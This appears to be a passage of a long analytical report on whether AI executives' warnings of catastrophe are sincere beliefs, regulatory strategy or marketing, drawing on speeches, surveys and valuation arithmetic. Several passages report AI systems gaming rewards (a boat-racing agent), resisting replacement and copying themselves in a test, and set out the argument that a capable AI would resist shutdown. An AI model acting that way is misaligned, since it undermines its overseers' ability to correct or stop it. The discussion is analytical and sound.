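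LeCun and Ng's expertise in machine learning gives weight to their views on what AI can do, but it is less help in judging why Altman or Amodei wanted regulation. Lobbying records and internal messages would be better evidence of that.

### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's reply

The White House made this accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

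Clark said he was "deeply afraid", partly because he thought today's language models have the same basic problem as an AI in a 2016 experiment at OpenAI. That AI, playing a boat-racing game, learned to drive in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. His other reasons were that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI had begun to write some of the code used to build its successors.

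David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

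Clark's proposals were milder than this suggests. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health and child safety, and publish details about models that misbehave. He did not propose that start-ups should need a licence before building anything. Reporting requirements can still cost small firms a larger share of their revenue, but they are a much weaker barrier than a licence.

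One passage does give Sacks's view some support. Clark observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and he wanted to tell far more people what worried the companies. Someone planning to use fear to win regulation might write this, but so might someone who expected a disaster and wanted governments to be ready for it.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, another venture capitalist, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Hoffman said his firm had invested in the company (Fortune, 2025).

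### Jensen Huang's accusations

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has criticised warnings about AI throughout 2026. In March he said that "warning is good, scaring is less good", as Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reported. By May he was harsher, saying that some CEOs have a "God complex", according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (2026). The phrase "doom marketing" comes from the headline of a June article in The News International, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), which does not quote Huang as using it.

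Huang came close to this view in September, when he suggested that fear of AI creates business in cybersecurity. "Who doesn't want their market to be hysterical about their product", he asked (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Bender and Serazio make the same accusation, that fear sells the product, and it could be true even if no legislature ever passed a law.

Later that month Huang said of the people who both build AI and predict the end of the world that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he also said he did not know their motives. Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, reports that Huang reached this conclusion because their behaviour made no sense to him. But a person can fear a technology and still prefer to build it rather than leave it to someone less careful. In 2015, OpenAI's founders gave much the same reason for building AI.

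In the same interview Huang said that the companies were "actually not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from existing laws. Sacks, by contrast, had accused Anthropic of encouraging too many new laws. Both could be right if a new law replaced older ones, for example by protecting a company from lawsuits once its model had passed a government safety test.

The argument about fixed costs does not depend on Huang's view of anyone's motives. In July 2026, after Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had published ideas for regulation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". That is a good reason to design certification carefully, whether or not the companies proposed it to hurt their competitors.

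Huang has a financial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry runs on and would probably sell fewer if development slowed. He also has a specific dispute with Amodei, who called that month for tighter controls on chips, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days earlier, Huang had argued that open models help American developers and defenders against cyberattacks, and had persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models. The Google and OpenAI signatures are some evidence against LeCun's claim that their leaders were trying to capture the industry at the expense of open models, though signing a letter commits a company to little.

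Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world, and Meta is also a large company. The dispute is therefore largely between big companies that make money in different ways. Stigler leaves out this kind of conflict when he writes about "the industry".

### Too little regulation or too much

Andreessen and Huang distrust the warnings as much as Bender, Hanna and Gebru do, but they want nearly opposite policies. Bender and Hanna want companies to answer for the harms AI is causing now. Andreessen thinks existing laws cover almost every bad use of AI, and Huang wants governments to apply those laws before writing new ones. Andreessen includes the "AI ethicist" among the professionals "paid to be doomers", and compares efforts to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation to thought policing.

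They also disagree about the technology. Bender and Hanna think warnings of doom make weak products look strong, while Andreessen and Huang think AI is enormously powerful and that fear will keep people from using it.

The two views lead to different expectations about lobbying. If companies issue warnings to avoid regulation, as Kayser-Bril argues, they should prefer voluntary promises and resist binding laws. If they want rules that protect them from competition, they should ask for binding laws, preferably expensive ones that also apply to small and open developers. A company that supports a binding law but wants small developers exempted is hard to accuse of trying to crush start-ups. Bender and Hanna could still object if the law dealt only with future catastrophes.

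## The view that the warnings are sincere and largely right

Bender, Hanna, Andreessen and Huang all attribute the warnings at least partly to what somebody gains from them. People who issue or endorse the warnings reply that mathematicians described the danger half a century before any frontier company existed.

### An argument older than the companies

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who later wrote *God and Golem, Inc.*, warned in *Science* that anyone who builds a machine that people cannot interrupt once it has started had better be quite sure of giving it the purpose they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing breaking German codes, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough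 to tell them how to control it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the worry at length in *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

This history makes it hard to believe that companies invented the danger to sell products. It doesn't explain why an executive repeats the argument now, or show that the argument is sound.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the modern version. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about such risks. The argument has four main steps:

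1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and to acquire resources, since a system that is off achieves nothing. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It does not require the system to fear death.
3. An AI that can improve itself may become better at making the next improvement, and so move far beyond human ability in a short time.
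4. When people notice that the AI is not doing what they meant, they will try to switch it off or change its goals. It will have a reason to resist, and if it is much more capable than they are, it will probably succeed.

Researchers have often seen systems pursue the wrong goal, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did when it drove in circles to collect points. The evidence on self-preservation is harder to interpret. In the case Hinton described in London, testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs, and critics dismiss the story for that reason. Bostrom's argument predicts this result, because a system that must reach its goal at all costs has a reason to avoid replacement. But the argument also predicts such behaviour from systems with ordinary instructions, and a test with such a forceful prompt cannot confirm that prediction.

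Dario Amodei said in an interview released in June 2026 that AI writes all or almost all of Anthropic's code and helps to develop its new models. Engineers still direct that work, so AI is not yet the self-improving machine that Good imagined.

Small differences over each step produce large differences over the conclusion. Someone who gives every step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the whole sequence at about 66%. At 50% a step, the result is about 6%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

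Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what LeCun and Yampolskiy had said on Lex Fridman's podcast. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They differ mainly over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress, with defences improving alongside attacks. For example, he thinks a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would need software that stayed free of bugs for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

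Some of the warnings don't depend on these four steps. Swoboda and colleagues describe a separate danger, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could instead propose thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. Making a working weapon is much harder than listing molecules, but this danger does not require a machine with godlike powers or goals of its own.

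### People with nothing to sell

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which gave him less reason to promote its products. Yoshua Bengio was a university professor when he began warning of catastrophe. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and depends on donors, so Andreessen could say that he too now benefits from alarm. But LawZero gives him little financial motive to raise alarm, since he could earn far more by building AI for a frontier company.

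Independent experts may still rely on evidence from AI companies. Hinton, for example, took his story about the self-copying chatbot from an Anthropic system card. If several eminent scientists repeat the same company's account, their repetition adds no independent evidence for it.

Surveys reach researchers who never appear on television. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements directly concern the warnings.

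| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, academics | Mean, industry | Mean, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
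| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

The 77% figure, which supporters of the warnings are likely to quote, is weaker evidence than it seems. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and also that people generally overstate the risk. Someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably hold both views.

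Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, though one might expect them to be the most alarmed if the warnings were mainly a sales pitch. However, fewer than twenty people in industry replied, and engineers' views may differ from those of chief executives. The low response rate is a larger problem, since people who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

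Field also found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Field thinks explaining the concepts better would help. Learning the argument may well make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it.

In a much larger but now dated survey from late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. According to Field's summary of the findings, roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The typical respondent therefore considered such an outcome unlikely, but not negligible.

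### Why a seller would advertise a hazard

Companies in dangerous industries have usually played down the harm they do. The cigarette makers who met in 1953, for example, asked for more research. A reader commenting on *Dear AI Companies*, an essay in which Newport tells the companies to stop "doom trolling", wrote that the fossil fuel industry concealed its harms. AI executives talk openly about the dangers of their products, so people who believe the warnings think the simplest explanation is that the executives mean them.

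The reader who made the comparison concluded instead that AI companies advertise harm for the same reason oil companies hid it, to raise their value. The comparison is also flawed because an AI company risks less by being candid. Smokers could have used a cigarette maker's admission in court, but warnings of extinction mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, including those of competitors.

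Anthropic's television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" opened on a burning house and went on to show facial recognition scanning a crowd, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones. The advertisement shows that Anthropic thought talk of danger could help its reputation. Fortune reports that Sam Altman took it for satire, and suggests that Amodei's approach may be turning users against AI. If Fortune is right, the advertisement was a bad way to sell AI, and Anthropic misjudged its effect, as companies sometimes do.

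Not every AI executive has talked like this. Amodei said in a September 2026 interview that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also has an interest in drawing that contrast, because it makes Anthropic look like the honest company.

### Amodei's answer to the charge of "doom marketing"

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes "doom marketing" as the accusation that Anthropic hypes its products as "so good that they're bad". Amodei answered his critics in a Bloomberg film on 10 June and in a longer version of the interview a week later. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript of the longer version, shows that the exchange was about jobs. The interviewer, Emily Chang, asked whether he still thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar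 jobs within one to five years.

Amodei said he was still about as concerned, but had never claimed to know what would happen. He called the figure "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". He complained that people cut his interviews down to three seconds of doom and leave out his proposals, such as a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. "My message is definitely not 'doom is coming'", he said, arguing that people needed to see the disruption coming so they could respond. The News International quotes him as adding that *The Adolescence of Technology* spends five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs. It also prints the line about his message as "no doom is coming", a reassuring forecast that he did not make.

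This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he only wants to frighten people, but a weaker one to Bender or Serazio, because a warning can advertise a product's power even when the speaker proposes a remedy. A token tax would apply to Anthropic's own sales, which counts slightly in his favour, but suggesting one in an interview doesn't commit him to anything.

Amodei also repeated his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that civilization collapses, and argued that Anthropic lowers the chance more than it raises it. According to The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, he agreed that 25% was too high when asked about an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. He compared himself to Leo Szilard rather than Robert Oppenheimer, according to a summary of the film in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). Szilard, a physicist, helped persuade the United States to start work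 on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and later petitioned against using it on Japanese cities without warning. His example also shows that people who help build a technology may have no say in how it is used.

Amodei said that Anthropic had cut off customers in China at a cost of several hundred million dollars, when that was a large part of its revenue, and he offered this as evidence that the company gives up money for its principles. If his figure is right, this was a real sacrifice, but it is better evidence that he fears Chinese power than that he fears extinction.

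In August he denied that warnings were the main reason the public dislikes AI. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust", he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. But if warnings do not put the public off, a company risks less by issuing them, so they are weaker evidence of its sincerity.

### Motive and truth

A claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it. A roofer who says a roof leaks wants the work, but the roof may still leak. Huang's remark that people who build AI and predict disaster must have "ulterior reasons" is therefore not evidence that their predictions are wrong.

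A speaker's stake in a claim matters when the listener cannot check it. Suppose a householder thinks there is a 10% chance that the roof leaks. An independent inspector would report a leak 80% of the time if there were one and 10% of the time if there were not, so that report should raise the householder's estimate to about 47%. A roofer who needs work might report a leak 90% of the time if there were one and 80% of the time if there were not. The roofer's report should raise the estimate only to about 11%, but it gives the householder no reason to lower it.

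People who can check a warning for themselves don't need to trust the person giving it. Amodei said that Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser, and Firefox's developers can examine every one. Nobody can check a 25% chance of collapse in the same way. When Amodei first gave his forecast about entry-level jobs, CNN (2025) pointed out that he cited no research for it. It added that if the head of a soda company talked like this about soda, people would assume he was lying or detached from reality.

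Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast's optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed over forecasts and over what causes what, but seldom over present facts. Forecasts and causal claims are the hardest for a listener to check, so a speaker's interest matters a good deal on both sides of the debate. A listener should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason as Amodei's alarm. Huang sells more chips if the industry grows quickly, and Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist".

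### True warnings, indefensible companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, think the danger is real and that nobody should be building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers cannot reliably choose what an AI will want because they grow it through training rather than design it part by part. They conclude that a careful company would kill everyone just as a careless one would, and they call for an international ban. They have a book to sell and an institute to fund, but the ban would end every frontier company's most ambitious project. Critics can still say that their warnings help the companies unintentionally, as Gebru said of Sanders.

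Amodei defends building the technology by arguing that others will build it anyway, so it is better to have a cautious company at the front. In September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. He said an "extra year or two" spent on making AI do what people intend could "greatly reduce the risk", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is far too hard for an extra year or two to make that difference. If they are right, a cautious company adds another competitor to the race and makes the race look respectable. Much therefore depends on how hard the technical problem is, and an executive can be sincere but wrong about that.

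Zvi Mowshowitz is among those who fall between these positions. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he praised much of Amodei's essay but objected to its dismissal of "doomerism". To someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, the word sounds like a criticism of their character rather than of their forecast.

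## The view that sincere belief and commercial interest support each other

Jensen Huang suspects people who build AI and predict disaster of having ulterior motives. Jacob Coxon, who worked with such people at OpenAI and Anthropic, says they are sincere. Some sociologists and journalists think this disagreement matters less than either side supposes, because belief and commercial interest can support each other without anyone lying. An executive who believes that AI will save or destroy humanity may raise money more easily because of that belief, and a company that has raised billions gives its staff reasons to go on believing.

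### How a promise can help to fulfil itself

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts about a technology affect people's decisions before anyone can know whether the forecasts are right. In *Promising technology*, an early work in the field, Van Lente (1993) argued that people convert promises into requirements. A promise is usually vague at first, so its supporters have to say what they need to carry it out, such as a new machine or a team of specialists, and ask someone to pay for it. Once they have the money, they are under pressure to deliver, and their competitors feel they must catch up. If part of the promise comes true, the supporters can make a larger one and ask for more money. One of Van Lente's examples was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

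OpenAI's history fits this pattern. Its founders began in 2015 with hopes about human-level AI and pledges from donors. In 2020 its researchers published evidence that larger models perform better, so pursuing those hopes now clearly required more chips and data. ChatGPT then fulfilled part of the promise. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, and in January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Three months later the company raised up to $40 billion more. But ChatGPT had many users by then, so investors may have been paying for the existing product rather than the promise of AGI.

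When a technology disappoints, its promoters can keep the promise alive by blaming too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready, according to *Democracy versus innovation* (2019), an essay on the blog of Udo Pesch at Delft University of Technology. Any of these explanations may be correct in a particular case, so it is hard to tell when one is an excuse. Promises also do not reliably fulfil themselves. AI's promoters have repeatedly made lofty ones, and *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* notes that these often proved unrealistic.

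### Acting as if the future were known

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert argues that a forecast can matter economically even if it turns out to be wrong. Investors cannot know the future, so they have to imagine it and act as if they were right, or they would never invest. Beckert calls these imagined futures "fictional expectations" because they describe something that does not exist yet, though the people who hold them may be entirely honest.

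Beckert gives several examples in *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism* (2016), an essay published shortly before the book. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The interest rates on Greek and Portuguese government debt fell at once, although nothing else about either economy had changed. In another example, *Dow 36,000* predicted in 1999 that the main American share index would more than triple within six years, but in 2005 the index was about where it had started.

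People act on what they expect, so anyone with money at stake has an interest in what others expect. Beckert calls the struggle to shape these expectations the "politics of expectations", and he counts central banks as well as marketing departments among the participants. Mario Draghi presumably meant his 2012 pledge to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and his sincerity did not make it less effective.

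Frightening stories usually drive investors away. In 1997 they took Thailand's troubles as a sign that other Asian economies were at risk and withdrew their money from countries such as Korea, which caused the difficulties they had feared. Those investors feared for their money. A warning of extinction may attract capital nonetheless because investors take it mainly as a sign that the product is powerful, as Bender argues. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) extended the study of promises to gloomy stories of this kind and asked why they had done so well in the media.

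### Promises too distant to check

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype" as a long-lasting form of overpromising in which people foresee a transformation of civilisation in an undefined future, which makes their claims almost impossible to check now. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product arrives and disappoints people. Belsunces Gonçalves regards AGI as the clearest case of deep hype and compares it to nuclear fusion and quantum computing.

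In this account, uncertainty keeps the promise of AGI attractive. Because the term has no agreed definition, a company can redefine its goal without admitting failure. Predicted dates also vary. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

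The value of AGI is just as unclear. Altman has assured investors that returns will come once the technology is fully developed, but has also said that AGI could arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". Nobody knows who would govern AGI either, which lets its builders offer to do so. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a system of identity and finance for a world transformed by AI. This means Altman can profit from AI and from a proposed solution to the problems it creates.

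The evidence consists of blog posts, interviews, testimony and company documents, and Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical. Such sources can show that executives' promises are vague and that their dates change, but showing that the vagueness brought in money would require comparing these companies with others that made more exact promises. Belsunces Gonçalves says that changes in the forecasts often reflect funding cycles, but does not match the forecasts to funding rounds. The paper also wrongly places a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's Senate testimony that May.

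Some of the forecasts are also easier to test than the theory suggests. In 2028, people who agree on a definition of AGI can check whether it has arrived by Legg's date, although a single 50% forecast cannot be proved wrong. Amodei's 2024 prediction that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later is a better example of deep hype, because almost any outcome is consistent with it. The paper's assertion that AGI is not technically feasible looks much weaker after Claude's progress on software tests, but the theory does not need that assertion, because people can overpromise about a technology that eventually works.

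Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They likewise concluded that people can judge how plausible such futures are but cannot prove or disprove them. The same limit applies to confident predictions that superintelligence will be safe.

### Why believers may end up in charge

Investors could fill an industry with believers without asking what anyone believes, and without anyone changing their mind or deceiving anyone. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want to start AI companies, 20 think AI will transform or end civilisation and 80 think it will be useful software. Fifteen of the believers and ten of the others propose very ambitious plans. If investors fund only those plans, believers will run 15 of the 25 funded companies, or 60%, although they were only 20% of the applicants. If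 the next round of funding requires even bolder plans, and 12 of the believers and four of the others provide them, believers will run three-quarters of the remaining companies.

Belsunces Gonçalves offers some support for the assumption about investors. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies hoping that a few will grow enormously, and according to the paper they explicitly encourage founders to overpromise. But this could reward bluffers as much as believers. Believers come out ahead only if they make big promises more often or more convincingly than bluffers, or are more willing to keep going when the work is hard. That seems likely, but it is an inference rather than a measured result.

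If the reasoning is right, the number of AI executives who sincerely expect a transformation is weak evidence that one is coming. They might hold their posts because of that belief, whether or not it is true. Their technical success is stronger evidence, since a founder who was wrong about larger models working better would probably have failed.

A similar process can operate among employees. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) is about OpenAI, says in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push* that the company adopted AGI as its goal when most scientists looked down on the term, and so attracted a small group who already believed in it. Hao told Big Think that some other employees, whom she had followed for years, had changed their beliefs dramatically after joining. She attributed this to spending every day among clever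 people who shared the same conviction.

Hao at first thought the talk of doom and utopia was only rhetoric. She changed her mind after interviewing people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families within a few years. In The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025), she says that many choose not to have children because they don't expect the world to last much longer. She gives no figure, but people are unlikely to make that decision to impress investors.

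### "Better us than someone worse"

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman gave his reason for building AI despite thinking it might kill everyone. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing it, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn pay similar to a start-up's.

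This private message became public with many others during Musk's lawsuit against Altman, as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* explains. Musk had similar worries about Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". The founders planned some restraint. According to emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed in November 2015 that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, but the proposed rule did not cover building it.

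The argument depends on the belief that nobody can stop AI, because otherwise the danger would be a reason to stop. If AI is coming anyway, a greater danger makes it more urgent to build it first, which takes money, chips and staff. By July 2023 Musk and Altman were rivals, and Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that they agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing to build a safe superintelligence for that reason.

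Whether the argument is sound depends partly on how a new company affects the race. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company then joins, with an even chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and their risks rise to 28% and 14%, the overall risk becomes 21%. The careful company has then slightly increased the overall risk by joining, even though it is still half as risky as its rival.

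Hao thinks OpenAI sped up the AI race. In *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview for Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2025), she says that DeepMind had talked about AGI before but had not treated it as a race that needed enormous resources. In her account, OpenAI presented itself as the good alternative to Google, tried to stay ahead by building ever larger models, and led the rest of the industry to follow. She compares the companies to the British, Dutch and French empires, each of which justified its expansion by claiming to be morally better than the others. If everyone reasons this way, believing that nobody can stop AI helps make it true.

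Hao's book draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, so her account of OpenAI's culture is well supported. Her account of Altman's motives is less secure, because he did not speak to her. She says he chose a non-profit with an inspiring mission because he could not match Google's money and needed another way to recruit researchers. Her evidence includes a 2013 blog post in which he quoted the saying that "the most successful people build religions" and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company. The post shows that he understood the practical value of a mission, but he could also have believed in OpenAI's mission.

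Hao's account of why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 suggests that not every warning about AI is a stunt. She eventually concluded that employees who feared catastrophe had led the decision, which many outsiders thought was a stunt, and that colleagues who did not share the fear resented the ridicule that followed.

### What would count against this view

The theory that belief and interest support each other is useful only if it rules something out, and it may not, because it fits honest and dishonest executives equally well. If an executive warns of disaster and raises money, a supporter of the theory can say that belief and interest have supported each other. If the executive stops warning and still raises money, the supporter can say that interest has reshaped the belief.

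This view would be seriously weakened if investors regularly abandoned founders for warning of catastrophe, or gave just as much to equally able founders who promised only useful software. It would also be seriously weakened if frontier companies usually stopped building, and accepted the loss, when they came to think their work more dangerous. A few resignations are not enough. When Coxon left Anthropic, the company carried on with people who still thought it right to build, as one would expect from the selection argument.

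The comparison with religion would be weaker if believers changed their minds in response to evidence, even when doing so was inconvenient. Hao's reporting includes evidence on both sides. She says both camps at OpenAI changed their minds a little after an open-source version of GPT-2 appeared and no disaster followed. But when GPT-5 increased public doubts about the company's progress, its developers became more resistant to criticism.

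The closest thing to a test inside a frontier company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. According to Big Think's summary of Hao's account, his side argued that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, while the other side feared that private capital would interfere with the mission. Altman's side won, as the theory would suggest. But if he had lost and OpenAI had then fallen behind for lack of money, supporters of the theory could have counted that as confirmation too. The theory would have been weakened if OpenAI had turned investors away and still remained at the frontier.

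## Do the claims raise money?

Critics who call warnings about AI a sales pitch assume that investors will pay more for a company after hearing them. In November 2026, Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A few weeks earlier, it had told prospective buyers in writing that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The warning plainly did not stop them from buying, but it is harder to tell whether they paid more because of it, because of the larger claim that AI will transform everything, or because Anthropic's sales were growing quickly.

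### A small chance of an enormous prize

Suppose an AI company has an ordinary business worth $200 billion, and investors see a 2% chance that it will build something that makes it worth $20 trillion. The company's expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 98% of $200 billion plus 2% of $20 trillion. The total is $596 billion, about two-thirds of which comes from the unlikely outcome.

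If an executive then persuades investors that the chance is 3%, the expected value rises to $794 billion. The extra percentage point adds $198 billion, almost as much as the whole ordinary business is worth. To add that much through its ordinary business, the company would have to nearly double it, and its accounts would soon show whether it had. Investors have no past cases to help them tell a 2% chance of superintelligence from a 3% chance, so a persuasive speaker can do a lot to change their estimate.

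The timing of the payoff matters as well as its size. If investors want a return of 10% a year, $20 trillion that arrives in fifteen years is worth about $4.8 trillion today, and the extra percentage point adds $46 billion. If it arrives in five years, it is worth $12.4 trillion today, and the extra point adds $122 billion. An executive who says that AGI is close can therefore raise the price without claiming that AGI will do more.

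### Why extinction barely changes the choice

Talk of extinction need not frighten investors away from AI companies, because selling the shares would not protect them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before either an AI company or a supermarket chain pays its shareholders anything. That risk lowers the expected payment from both companies by a tenth, so the AI shares remain as attractive relative to the supermarket's as they were before.

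Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, put this in general form. Economists price an asset by multiplying its payment in each possible future by a factor *M*, which measures how much investors today value an extra dollar in that future, and then averaging over all the futures. For two assets A and B that pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices is

V(A) / V(B) = E[M × A] / E[M × B] = E[M × A, given M > 0] / E[M × B, given M > 0]

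*M* is zero in futures where humanity goes extinct, because nobody is left to want a dollar. Those futures add nothing to the fraction's numerator or denominator, so the probability of survival cancels out.

This holds only if the two assets pay on the same date, and they often don't. If the chance of extinction is 5% a year, a payment due next year has a 95% chance of reaching a living owner, and a payment due in twenty years has a 36% chance. Supermarkets pay dividends now, while AI companies expect most of their profits later, so an investor who took the danger seriously should value AI shares slightly less. A disaster that left survivors would hurt AI companies much more, because the survivors could sue them or ban their products.

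The danger can also reduce the expected value of the prize. Suppose investors believe that the company has a 6% chance of building a superintelligence, but that it would kill everyone in half of those cases. That leaves a 3% chance of the $20 trillion, and the company is worth about $788 billion. If the superintelligence would kill everyone in all of those cases, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, there is no prize and the company is worth less than its ordinary business, so their warning gives investors no reason to buy. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of disaster leaves at least a 75% chance that people survive to enjoy the benefits, so an investor who believes him has good reason to buy.

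### What the companies have told investors

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could accept investors' money. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Such a limit would be pointless unless somebody thought returns might exceed it.

TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman told an audience in May 2019 that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. He said the company had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. He admitted that this sounded like a television comedy. In its agreement with investors, OpenAI also advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money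 would play after AGI.

A cautious lawyer might have written that sentence to prevent lawsuits, but it also describes the product as something that could make money obsolete. Microsoft invested $1 billion two months after Altman's talk, but it also gained a large cloud computing customer, so the investment does not show that Microsoft believed the promise.

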